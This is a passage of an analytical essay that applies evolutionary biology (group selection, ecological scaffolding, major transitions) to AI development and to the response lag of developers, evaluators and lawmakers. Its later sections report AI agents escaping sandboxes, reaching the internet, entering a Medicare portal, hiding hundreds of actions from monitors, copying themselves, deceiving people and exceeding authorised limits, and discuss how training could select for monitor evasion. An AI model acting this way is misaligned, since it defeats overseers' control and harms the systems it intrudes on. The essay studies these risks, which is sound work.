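Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appeared, so oxygen alone may not explain the delay. Their account also holds only if the environmental changes were themselves likely, which nobody has established.

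### From biological dates to AI

If transitions depend on hard steps, accidental transitions among AI systems should be extremely unlikely because there are so few trials. Any transition that did occur would probably come from design, or from training that happened to reward most of the necessary changes.

On Lynch's account, unnecessary features should accumulate, because with an effective population size of eight, selection can fail to remove features that reduce fitness by several per cent. A team of agents might keep an unnecessary shared log for years because nobody bothers to delete it, and later agents might come to depend on it to divide their work. But this process is slow without frequent new variants, and engineers can simplify a system at any time. If Matheson's group is right, the number of harmful side effects in each new model would matter more than the number of lineages.

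If Mills and colleagues are right, the timing of a rare step would depend on when conditions allow it. For AI, those conditions might include cheap computing power, lasting memory, and permission for agents to copy themselves. Several developers' systems might then make a similar transition within a short period, unless the first to do so prevented the others from following. These conditions would therefore be a better guide to the timing than the number of model releases.

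None of these accounts can be used to convert the age of a biological transition into a date for AI. The eukaryotic cell appeared up to two billion years after life began. If cells divided once a day, that period spanned about 7 × 10¹¹ generations, which would take 230 billion years at OpenAI's rate of main releases. If bacteria and archaea had always multiplied at today's rate, the period also included about 3 × 10³⁹ births, and 10⁸ training runs a year would take 3 × 10³¹ years to match them. The same event therefore gives forecasts of two billion, 230 billion or 3 × 10³¹ years, depending on whether the analyst counts years, generations or births. All three forecasts assume, without evidence, that AI needs as many years, generations or births as cells did.

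## Selection between groups when there are few groups

A transition in individuality is complete only when natural selection acts on whole groups. Having many members is not enough, since an elephant has trillions of cells but counts as one group. Selection can improve groups if there are many of them, they differ in ways that their offspring groups inherit, and they are born and die often enough to offset the effects of competition among their members.

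### The best of six and the best of a thousand

Suppose each group has a score for how well its members work together, and the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The best of six random groups lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 lies about 3.24 above it. For *n* groups, the average lead of the best is

*E*(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

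Here φ(*x*) is the height of the normal curve at a score of *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of groups that score below *x*. The formula averages every possible score, weighting each by the chance that one group has it and the other *n* − 1 score lower.

The breeder's equation gives the improvement expected from this lead. Suppose every new group descends from the best old group and keeps a fifth of its lead, while competition within groups lowers their scores by 0.1 standard deviations a week. The table shows how long a round of selection can last before this decline cancels the gain.

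| Number of groups | Average lead of the best | Gain per round | Longest round that still breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.25 | 2.5 weeks |
| 60 | 2.32 | 0.46 | 4.6 weeks |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 6.5 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 9.7 weeks |

The gain rises slowly with the number of groups, so how faithfully groups pass on their lead can matter more than how many groups there are. Six groups that passed on their whole lead would gain 1.27 per round, about twice as much as 1,000 groups that passed on a fifth of it.

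Having few groups causes other problems. In about one round out of nine, the best of six groups is less than half a standard deviation above the mean. Breeding from only the best group also removes the inherited differences between groups, so selection has little effect until new differences arise. With 1,000 groups, a breeder could keep the best 50 as parents, and they would still average about two standard deviations above the mean, compared with only 0.95 for the best two of six.

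### Reeds in a pond

Early in a transition, groups have no way of reproducing as groups. Rainey explains how the environment might provide one, using the example of bacteria in a pond where only the surface has enough oxygen. A single cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat around the reed at the surface. The mat eventually becomes too heavy and sinks, and cells from a mat on another reed take its place.

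Different cells founded the mats, so the mats vary. A mat reproduces when one of its cells colonizes an empty reed, and the new mat resembles the old one because it grew from that cell. The mats therefore form a Darwinian population, even though the cells have not evolved any trait that makes groups reproduce. Biologists call this ecological scaffolding. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes the scaffold as a set of separate patches with limited resources and little movement between them. Without the reeds, the mats would immediately stop being units of selection.

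In 2020 Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Rainey published a mathematical model of this process. Each patch starts with one cell, whose descendants multiply until they run short of food and begin to die. At a fixed time, some of the living cells move to new patches, so patches with more survivors start more of the next generation of patches.

Evolution favoured fast growth when cells moved after ten average cell lifetimes, but slower growth when they moved after 30, because by then fast-growing cells had used up their food. Faster cells still outcompeted slower ones within any patch, but few cells survived to leave patches full of fast growers.

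The researchers then allowed cells to produce sterile offspring that helped other cells to move. Cells evolved to produce a sterile cell in about 15 per cent of divisions when movement came late, but when it came early, sterile cells gave no net benefit unless cells could evolve to grow much faster. The time between group generations can therefore determine which traits evolve, not just how quickly.

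This result depends on each patch having a single founder. The researchers expected that several founders would increase competition inside a patch and weaken the resemblance between parent and offspring patches.

### Sixty communities of bacteria

Rainey's colleagues Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested scaffolding with two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in a fluorescent protein, which glowed red in one strain and green in the other. An equal mixture looked yellow. They put a mixture into each of 60 wells in a plastic plate to make 60 separate communities.

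Every 48 hours, the researchers chose the 30 communities closest to yellow and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and started a new community from each sample. In a control experiment, they chose the 30 parents at random. Both experiments ran for 35 cycles, or 70 days.

In the control, every community ended up entirely green, because green cells grew faster. Under selection for yellow, the communities kept both colours. The share of green cells in a sample of 100 from an equal mixture typically differs from half by about five percentage points, so even offspring communities of the same parent varied in colour. The experimenters offset the green cells' advantage within each community by discarding the greener communities.

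The experiment is good evidence that a few dozen groups can be enough for selection between groups, even when half of them reproduce. However, the experimenters supplied the wells, the samples and the standard of success. Rainey predicts that cells under such selection would eventually evolve ways to keep the balance themselves, but his reported results do not show this.

He explains why they might with a simple example. Suppose only one offspring community in ten closely resembles its parent. A mutation then makes red cells interact with green ones, so half of a community's offspring resemble it. Communities with the mutation will soon replace the others, because more of their offspring pass the next round of selection.

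With few groups, the population may not last long enough for such a mutation to appear. If each new community independently has a one in ten chance of being good enough, all 60 will fail in the same round 0.2 per cent of the time. If there are only six, all of them will fail 53 per cent of the time. With the mutation, all six will fail 1.6 per cent of the time.

### How group inheritance could evolve

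*Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) simulates the evolution that Rainey predicts. The model had 1,000 groups of red and blue cells and ran for 10,000 group generations. Each group started from 15 cells, and red cells initially grew faster. In each group generation, the simulation removed the 200 groups furthest from an equal mixture of red and blue and replaced them with offspring of the others.

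When the simulation removed groups at random instead, all the mixed groups disappeared within ten generations. Selection kept both colours present, but most groups were too red for the first few tens of generations. The average reached an equal mixture only around generation 7,000. By then, most groups moved close to an equal mixture as they grew, even if their founders were mostly one colour.

Cells had evolved to grow so fast that groups reached their full size before selection took place. The final mixture therefore depended on how the colours competed for space rather than on which grew faster. In a simulation with constant growth rates, evolution also moved towards a state in which red cells held back blue ones but blue cells had no effect on red. Let *R* and *B* be the numbers of red and blue cells, in units of 1,500. With the strengths of competition within each colour from the main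 simulation, the numbers stop changing when

0.8*R* = 1 and 0.3*B* + 0.5*R* = 1

The first equation gives *R* = 1.25 regardless of how many blue cells there are. Substituting this into the second gives *B* = 1.25 as well. A group founded by twelve red and three blue cells therefore grows towards the same equal mixture as a group founded by three red and twelve blue.

Doulcier and colleagues then stopped selecting for colour. Groups of the original cells lost one colour within ten generations, but the evolved groups kept a stable mixture for more than 200, even with new mutations, so they could maintain it without the experimenter's selection, at least for a while.

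When the colours could not affect each other, their growth rates evolved to be equal, but a group that by chance started with too much red stayed too red. The only remedy was to discard bad groups, and Doulcier and colleagues warn that this is likely to fail if selection is strong and groups are few. They did not calculate how the risk of losing every group depends on the number of groups, so the model does not show whether six groups could evolve a way to correct these chance errors.

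Time is also an obstacle. At two generations a year, the pace assumed earlier for frontier models, 7,000 generations would take 3,500 years. If software copied groups every hour, the same number would take less than ten months.

### Teams of AI agents

A company can start thousands of teams of agents from a single model, so groups can be numerous even if lineages are few. The teams share the same weights but can differ in their instructions, tools, number of members, division of work and memory files. A computer can copy all of these exactly, which could make inheritance much more reliable than it was among Rainey's bacteria.

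A team's success also depends on luck. Suppose a company runs 1,000 teams, and differences in set-up account for a fifth of the variation in their scores. If every team has a different set-up, copying the best team improves the average score by about 0.65 standard deviations. If the company instead tries six set-ups with about 167 teams each, it can average out most of the luck, and copying the best set-up improves the average by about 0.56 standard deviations. A hundred set-ups with ten teams each would give a larger improvement than either, about 0.95 standard deviations.

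Having few variants is therefore less of a handicap when a developer can test each one many times. This also applies to frontier models, since each of the six lineages can run millions of times. But repeated testing cannot reveal an ability that none of the six has.

Competition inside a team could still harm the team. Suppose some agents write code and others check it, and the software starts more agents of whichever kind completes the most tasks. If writing is quicker than checking, writers will crowd out checkers, much as green cells crowded out red ones, and the team's code will get worse. A new team will inherit this imbalance if the developer copies the current team, including its members and memory files, but not if the developer copies only the original set-up.

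In both cases, the developer has the same role as the reeds or the plastic plate. The team would be closer to being an individual if its members arranged for it to be copied and kept its parts in balance without the developer's help.

A group of agents can act together without being a unit of selection. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, METR studied roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that had coordinated through their message board. As far as is publicly known, the group left no offspring groups. Selection between groups could have begun if later groups had started with copies of earlier boards and the more useful boards had spread to more groups.

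### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) propose a much larger group, made up of humans and AI together. They argue that as people and AI come to depend on each other, they could function as one individual, with selection acting on the whole. Their main comparison is the eukaryotic cell. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre of information.

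The institute lists three early signs: AI already influences people's choice of partners and careers, people and AI shape each other's behaviour, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. These are signs of dependence, which does not create a population of groups. Shi (2026) similarly argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that people and AI could become more closely integrated in how they handle information without forming a new unit of selection.

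The small number of groups is a serious difficulty for the proposal. Rainey and Hochberg ask readers to imagine a global AI system that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". If everyone used the same system, humanity and its AI would be one group, with no other group to compete against. Selection could still favour people who used the system well, but this would be selection between people.

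In a blog post with the same title, Bownds (2025) reads the article as suggesting that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI. There would then be more than one group, but the groups would not have offspring. Rainey argued in 2023 that human societies, unlike beehives, do not leave offspring that resemble them. He compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain.

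His earlier proposal, in which each child receives an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, would create many more groups, possibly billions, because each person and device would form a pair. Rainey considers the objection that people have long passed on tools such as hammers, which also affect their owners' success. He replies that AI differs because it can learn from its user and respond immediately. He thinks dependence could therefore grow quickly once pairs reproduced together.

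But a human generation lasts much longer than a piece of software. If a company updated the devices six times a year, it would make 150 updates in 25 years. Even if each update preserved 98 per cent of the differences between families' devices, only about five per cent would remain at the end. Selection between pairs would then have little inherited variation to act on among the AIs, unless families could keep their devices' distinctive traits through each update.

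### New individuals from within a lineage

The eukaryotic cell began with two separate lineages, but people make AI. Rainey's 2026 paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, therefore asks how a lineage might produce a new component and later come to pass it from parents to offspring, which he calls an autogenic transition.

Some of what would be needed has happened in biology. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as cells of one animal and now spread between animals. They have become separate Darwinian populations, which shows that a new lineage can arise inside an existing organism, but they harm their hosts. In Hammerschmidt's experiment, by contrast, the "cheats" that arose within bacterial mats became the means by which the mats reproduced.

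Rainey describes three ways AI might take part in such a change. It could remain a lasting system that does not reproduce but affects which people succeed. It could form its own reproducing lineages, which then become partners of human lineages. Or people could pass it to their children as part of their upbringing, as in his device example. Only reproducing AI lineages and inherited AI could produce a population of human–AI groups, and Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest case of an autogenic transition.

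The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says the paper does not predict that any of this will happen. Human–AI groups would first have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. The table applies these conditions to the groups discussed here and to companies, with rough estimates of their numbers.

| Possible group | Number | Main condition not yet met |
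|---|---|---|
| Humanity and one global AI system | One | Other groups, and reproduction |
| A society and its AI systems | Hundreds | Offspring societies that resemble their parents |
| A person and an inherited AI system | Billions | A reliable rule of inheritance, with differences that last a generation |
| A company and its AI systems | Millions | New companies copied from old ones |

Companies may be the most plausible candidates for selection between groups. They are numerous, they turn over much faster than human generations, and AI could make their routines easier to copy. Rainey suggests that market competition could then favour companies whose AI systems most reliably produced similar companies. He expects these companies would tend to select and keep staff who followed the AI's routines.

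He also warns that people might not control the resulting individual, even though they made the AI. In the eukaryotic cell, the bacterium's descendants lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus.

Evidence of selection between companies of this kind would have to show that new companies built from an existing company's AI systems resemble that company more than they resemble others in the same business. It would also have to show that companies with certain inherited traits leave more such offspring than their rivals do. Heavy use of AI alone would not be enough.

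## The response time of developers, evaluators and lawmakers

A hard winter kills the weaker birds in a flock without anyone having to judge them. People who select among AI models have more to do. They must observe what a model does, judge whether it is acceptable, decide on a response and then act, usually on the next model. The response lag is the time between a change in AI models and the human decision that answers it. Dividing it by the time between models gives the lag in generations:

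*G* = *L*/*T*

Here *L* is the lag and *T* is the time from one model to the next. OpenAI's main releases came 115 days apart on average. If the company needed 230 days to find a flaw and decide how to correct it, the lag would be two generations, and it could release two more models with the same flaw. If it released a model every month, 230 days would be nearly eight generations.

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, argued that people at first know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, but that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The legal scholar Gary Marchant describes a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in which technology speeds up while legislation, regulation and the courts slow down. Some rules then become obsolete, and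 some new problems have no rules at all. Faster lawmaking would help with Marchant's problem but would not by itself remove Collingridge's, because lawmakers would still have to know what to forbid.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The EU's governments and Parliament added some during the negotiations and agreed on the text in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The process from proposal to enforcement power took 1,929 days, or about 17 generations at OpenAI's average pace.

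In the two years between the EU AI Act's entry into force and the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers, 19 models set a new record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, about one every 38 days. GPT-4 was the best-known frontier model when negotiators agreed on the Act's text. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025, fifteen months before the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models.

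These counts exaggerate the problem in one respect, because the Act regulates classes of model rather than individual models. A model released in 2026 therefore falls under rules written in 2023. Developers can also start to comply before enforcement begins. The lag does more harm when a new technology does not fit the law's categories, as general-purpose models did not fit the 2021 proposal. Enforcement can also be delayed, as in July 2026, when the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

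### Tests that stop working

Evaluators need tests that the best models cannot yet pass. The first ARC puzzles, which François Chollet published in 2019, remained too hard for language models for about five years. More recent tests have remained too hard for only months. In July 2025 the best model solved about five per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch AI said the tier could no longer be used to distinguish between the best models. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, the best score under standard conditions rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent between March and September 2026.

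Giving a test longer tasks extends its useful life only briefly. If the longest task that models can manage doubles in length every 89 days, as METR estimated for the period since 2024, a test whose hardest tasks are 16 times longer than that will last for four doublings, or about a year. Doubling the length of those tasks adds only 89 days. METR warned in May 2026 that its own tasks had become too short for the best models, and it took about six months to publish results from longer ones.

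Evaluators can also be slow to notice faults in their own tests. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. OpenAI introduced the programming test SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped recommending it 18 months later. By then, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the problems they failed had tests that rejected correct solutions.

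Outside testers often get little time with a model before its release. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to test GPT-4, but that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days with its models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

A review of a company's internal systems can find problems that a test of the finished model cannot. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026 and announced the results on 22 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that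 affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Incidents

Incidents can reveal behaviour that tests missed, if the right people hear about them. An AI agent gained access to a US Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra a week before the government found out. The delay was shorter for the attack on Hugging Face. It began on 11 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

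A correction can also exist for months before it reaches users. In October OpenAI disclosed a security flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in much popular web software. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but did not release a new version at the time, so systems that used Brotli stayed exposed.

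The table compares lags for laws, tests and incidents. It converts days to generations in two ways, using the average time between OpenAI's main releases and the average time between record-setting models from all developers.

| Change and response | Days | OpenAI main releases | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act enters into force; the Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | 731 | 6.4 | 19 |
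| METR's tasks become too short; METR publishes results from longer ones | About 180 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| An agent enters the Medicare portal; the government learns of it | 84 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| A research model reaches the internet in September; OpenAI pauses training | Less than 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The company that ran the model responded fastest. It could see the problem and act without asking anyone else. The Medicare figure covers only the time until the government knew, so a full response would have taken longer.

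### What a late decision gets wrong

When the lag is long, people judge models that developers have already replaced. Their judgement is still useful if the new models resemble the old ones. Suppose a regulator ranks developers by how honest their models are, and the scores of successive models from the same developer correlate at ρ. If the correlation is multiplied by ρ with each further generation, a developer whose old model scored *d* standard deviations above average is expected to have a model that scores ρ*ᴳ* × *d* standard deviations above average *G* generations later. The table shows how much of the old lead remains.

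| Lag in generations | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 96% |
| 6 | 2% | 26% | 89% |
| 17 | Almost 0 | 2% | 71% |

The best of six developers leads the average by 1.27 standard deviations. If the regulator picks the developer that looked best on evidence six generations old, and ρ is 0.8, that developer's expected lead is only 0.33 standard deviations.

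Evidence about a stable trait remains accurate as it ages, but the trait has time to spread in the meantime. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, each model passes it to its successor with a probability of 90 per cent, and the developer removes it only after six further models. On average, 5.2 of the seven models will have had the flaw. If the weights are public, other people's derivatives may keep the flaw even after the developer removes it.

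People can select against a flaw only after someone notices it, so faster decisions don't help before then. Fast decisions can also be wrong. Boudry cites the decision by Denmark and other countries to stop using the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic because of rare blood clots. He argues that the suspension led to deaths, because the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. An AI developer that withdrew a model after every alarming report could make similar mistakes, though usually with less at stake.

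### The comparison with antibiotics

The lag in medicine is far longer when counted in generations. A new antibiotic usually takes ten to fifteen years to develop, in which time bacteria that divide once a day go through about 3,700 to 5,500 generations. Resistance can appear much sooner than a replacement drug. Doctors began to use methicillin around 1960, and British researchers reported resistant staphylococci in 1961. Vancomycin, however, had been in use for about thirty years before resistant enterococci were first reported.

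Doctors have slowed resistance partly by combining drugs, as they do for tuberculosis. If one bacterium in 10⁸ resists the first drug, one in 10⁸ resists the second, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in 10¹⁶ resists both. An infection is very unlikely to contain such a bacterium, so the treatment can work even if nobody responds quickly to new mutations. Several independent safeguards could similarly give AI developers more time. But an agent can search for a way past each safeguard in turn, whereas a bacterium depends on random mutations. In OpenAI's security tests after the September incident, agents found weaknesses that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet.

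HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AI systems will select most strongly for traits that help them escape control. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way. The warning applies less directly to a deployed model, because evading a monitor does not give it offspring. During training, however, such selection could easily occur. If a monitor stops the agents it catches breaking rules, and the developer rewards the remaining agents for finishing their tasks, the next version may learn from rule-breaking that the monitor missed.

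### The debate in PNAS

The HUN-REN warning comes from a paper that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry helped found the theory of major transitions. In their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes.

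In the breeding scenario, a slow response mainly causes delay, because the breeder can refuse to breed from any animal until a decision is ready. In an ecosystem, reproduction continues while people deliberate. Müller and his co-authors expect AI evolution to be fast because AI systems could inherit improvements acquired during use and redesign themselves, without waiting for random mutations. Steels calls its potential speed "deeply alarming". Müller and his co-authors want central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

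Boudry replied in *PNAS* that they had overstated how close this danger is. In a longer version of his argument, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he says that AI remains domesticated. One of his examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of programming agents that rewrite their own code. Müller's group had cited it as a step towards open-ended evolution. An agent's chance of producing offspring depends mostly on its scores in two coding tests that people chose, so Boudry regards the process as selective breeding by people, even though an AI model writes the changes.

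Müller's group argued that central control is already missing where developers publish weights, because many users and competitors then copy and modify the models, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the dog breeds, and having many selectors with different aims may make it less likely that one selfish type takes over. This is a good answer to the claim that such selection is blind, but a weaker one to concerns about response time, because no single breeder can stop the others, and a flaw that everyone agrees is dangerous may persist wherever someone keeps a copy of the model.

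HUN-REN also points out that farmers bred animals to be easier to control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which could make control harder. Boudry replies that decades of selection for stronger chess programs have not made them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is weak evidence about agents that can run code and use the internet. Boudry also notes that when models deceive people, companies retrain them and select against the behaviour in later releases. Companies can respond quickly this way to deception they notice, but the retraining may not affect deception they miss.

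In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour because they will not understand how the systems work inside. They call this kind of evaluation "phenotypic", after phenotype, the biological term for an organism's observable traits. It may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this is probably true and "not without risk", but points out that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

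A rough calculation supports Müller's side on this point. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one task out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, and evaluators would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. At ten minutes per result, judging them would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work by one person. If users gave the model ten million tasks a day, they would meet the failure about a hundred times on the first day. Every instance of the model would have the flaw from the start, whereas a dog breeder who overlooks a bad temper produces only a few dangerous puppies.

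Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but it would still allow an ecosystem to start if the copies varied and some spread better than others. The dispute is mainly about how much time remains, since Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

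Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how to tell when an AI system is leaving the breeder scenario. They would check whether the system can start new copies, keep changes to its prompts, memory or code, generate new variants and reach outside services, and whether anything selects among the variants. Developers would record the descent of instructions, memories and tools as well as weights. Release would depend on conditions fixed in advance, such as no unsupervised self-deployment and successful shutdown tests. Fixing the conditions beforehand would not help with dangers that nobody thought to include, but it would shorten the lag for others, because regulators would not have to start debating what is acceptable after a problem appears.

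### Stopping the clock

Lenski can freeze his bacteria, but nobody can halt a wild population while deciding how to respond. AI developers halted some of their work several times in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a restricted computing environment. The pause in training models for deployment lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

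OpenAI paused training in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments, and the company repaired the weaknesses they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began. Late in September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

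These decisions are strong evidence that developers can stop a model before release, even a commercially valuable one, but weaker evidence that slower institutions will have time to respond. Adding an eleven-day pause to a 115-day interval between releases would reduce the Medicare lag only from 0.73 to 0.67 generations. The two-year wait for enforcement of the AI Act would have equalled one generation only if OpenAI had left two years between releases.

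Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to learn when the pause had ended. The company announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so anyone relying on that announcement learned of it 22 days late. Shelving a model does not necessarily end its line, because the developer can still use it internally or train a successor from its weights or on its output.

### Whether people can keep up

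When one developer pauses, the others can continue. During OpenAI's eleven-day pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. If customers leave a developer that pauses, competition favours developers that do not. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work later that year, so competition had not made pauses impossible. Those pauses were short, so they do not show whether a company would accept one long enough to lose its place at the frontier.

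Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that he favoured keeping several options open, and preferred systems made of many small units to those made of a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has nearly the opposite structure, with few developers. This gives a regulator fewer companies to watch, but withdrawing one model could disrupt a large share of users, which gives people a reason to delay the withdrawal.

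AI may also shorten the time between models. Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than one per cent in February. The figure is uncertain, partly because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said in September that its AI could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. If such work halved the time between main releases to about 58 days, any lag that stayed the same in days would double when measured in generations.

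AI can shorten the lag too. During OpenAI's eleven-day pause, its agents found previously unknown flaws and the company repaired them. People alone would probably have taken much longer. If AI halved both development and evaluation time, the lag measured in generations would not change. But evaluators might save time by accepting the judgement of a model that shares the tested model's blind spots. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, which is a reason to use judges from other developers and to have people check a sample of the results.

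OpenAI's account of its tests also needs outside checking. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but earlier that year METR and Redwood had found a way to hide hundreds of actions in its systems. AI agents could repeat such checks every day. Parliamentary votes, court cases and public consultations are harder to speed up, because part of their purpose is to give people time to object. Laws are therefore likely to fall more model generations behind, even if testing keeps pace.
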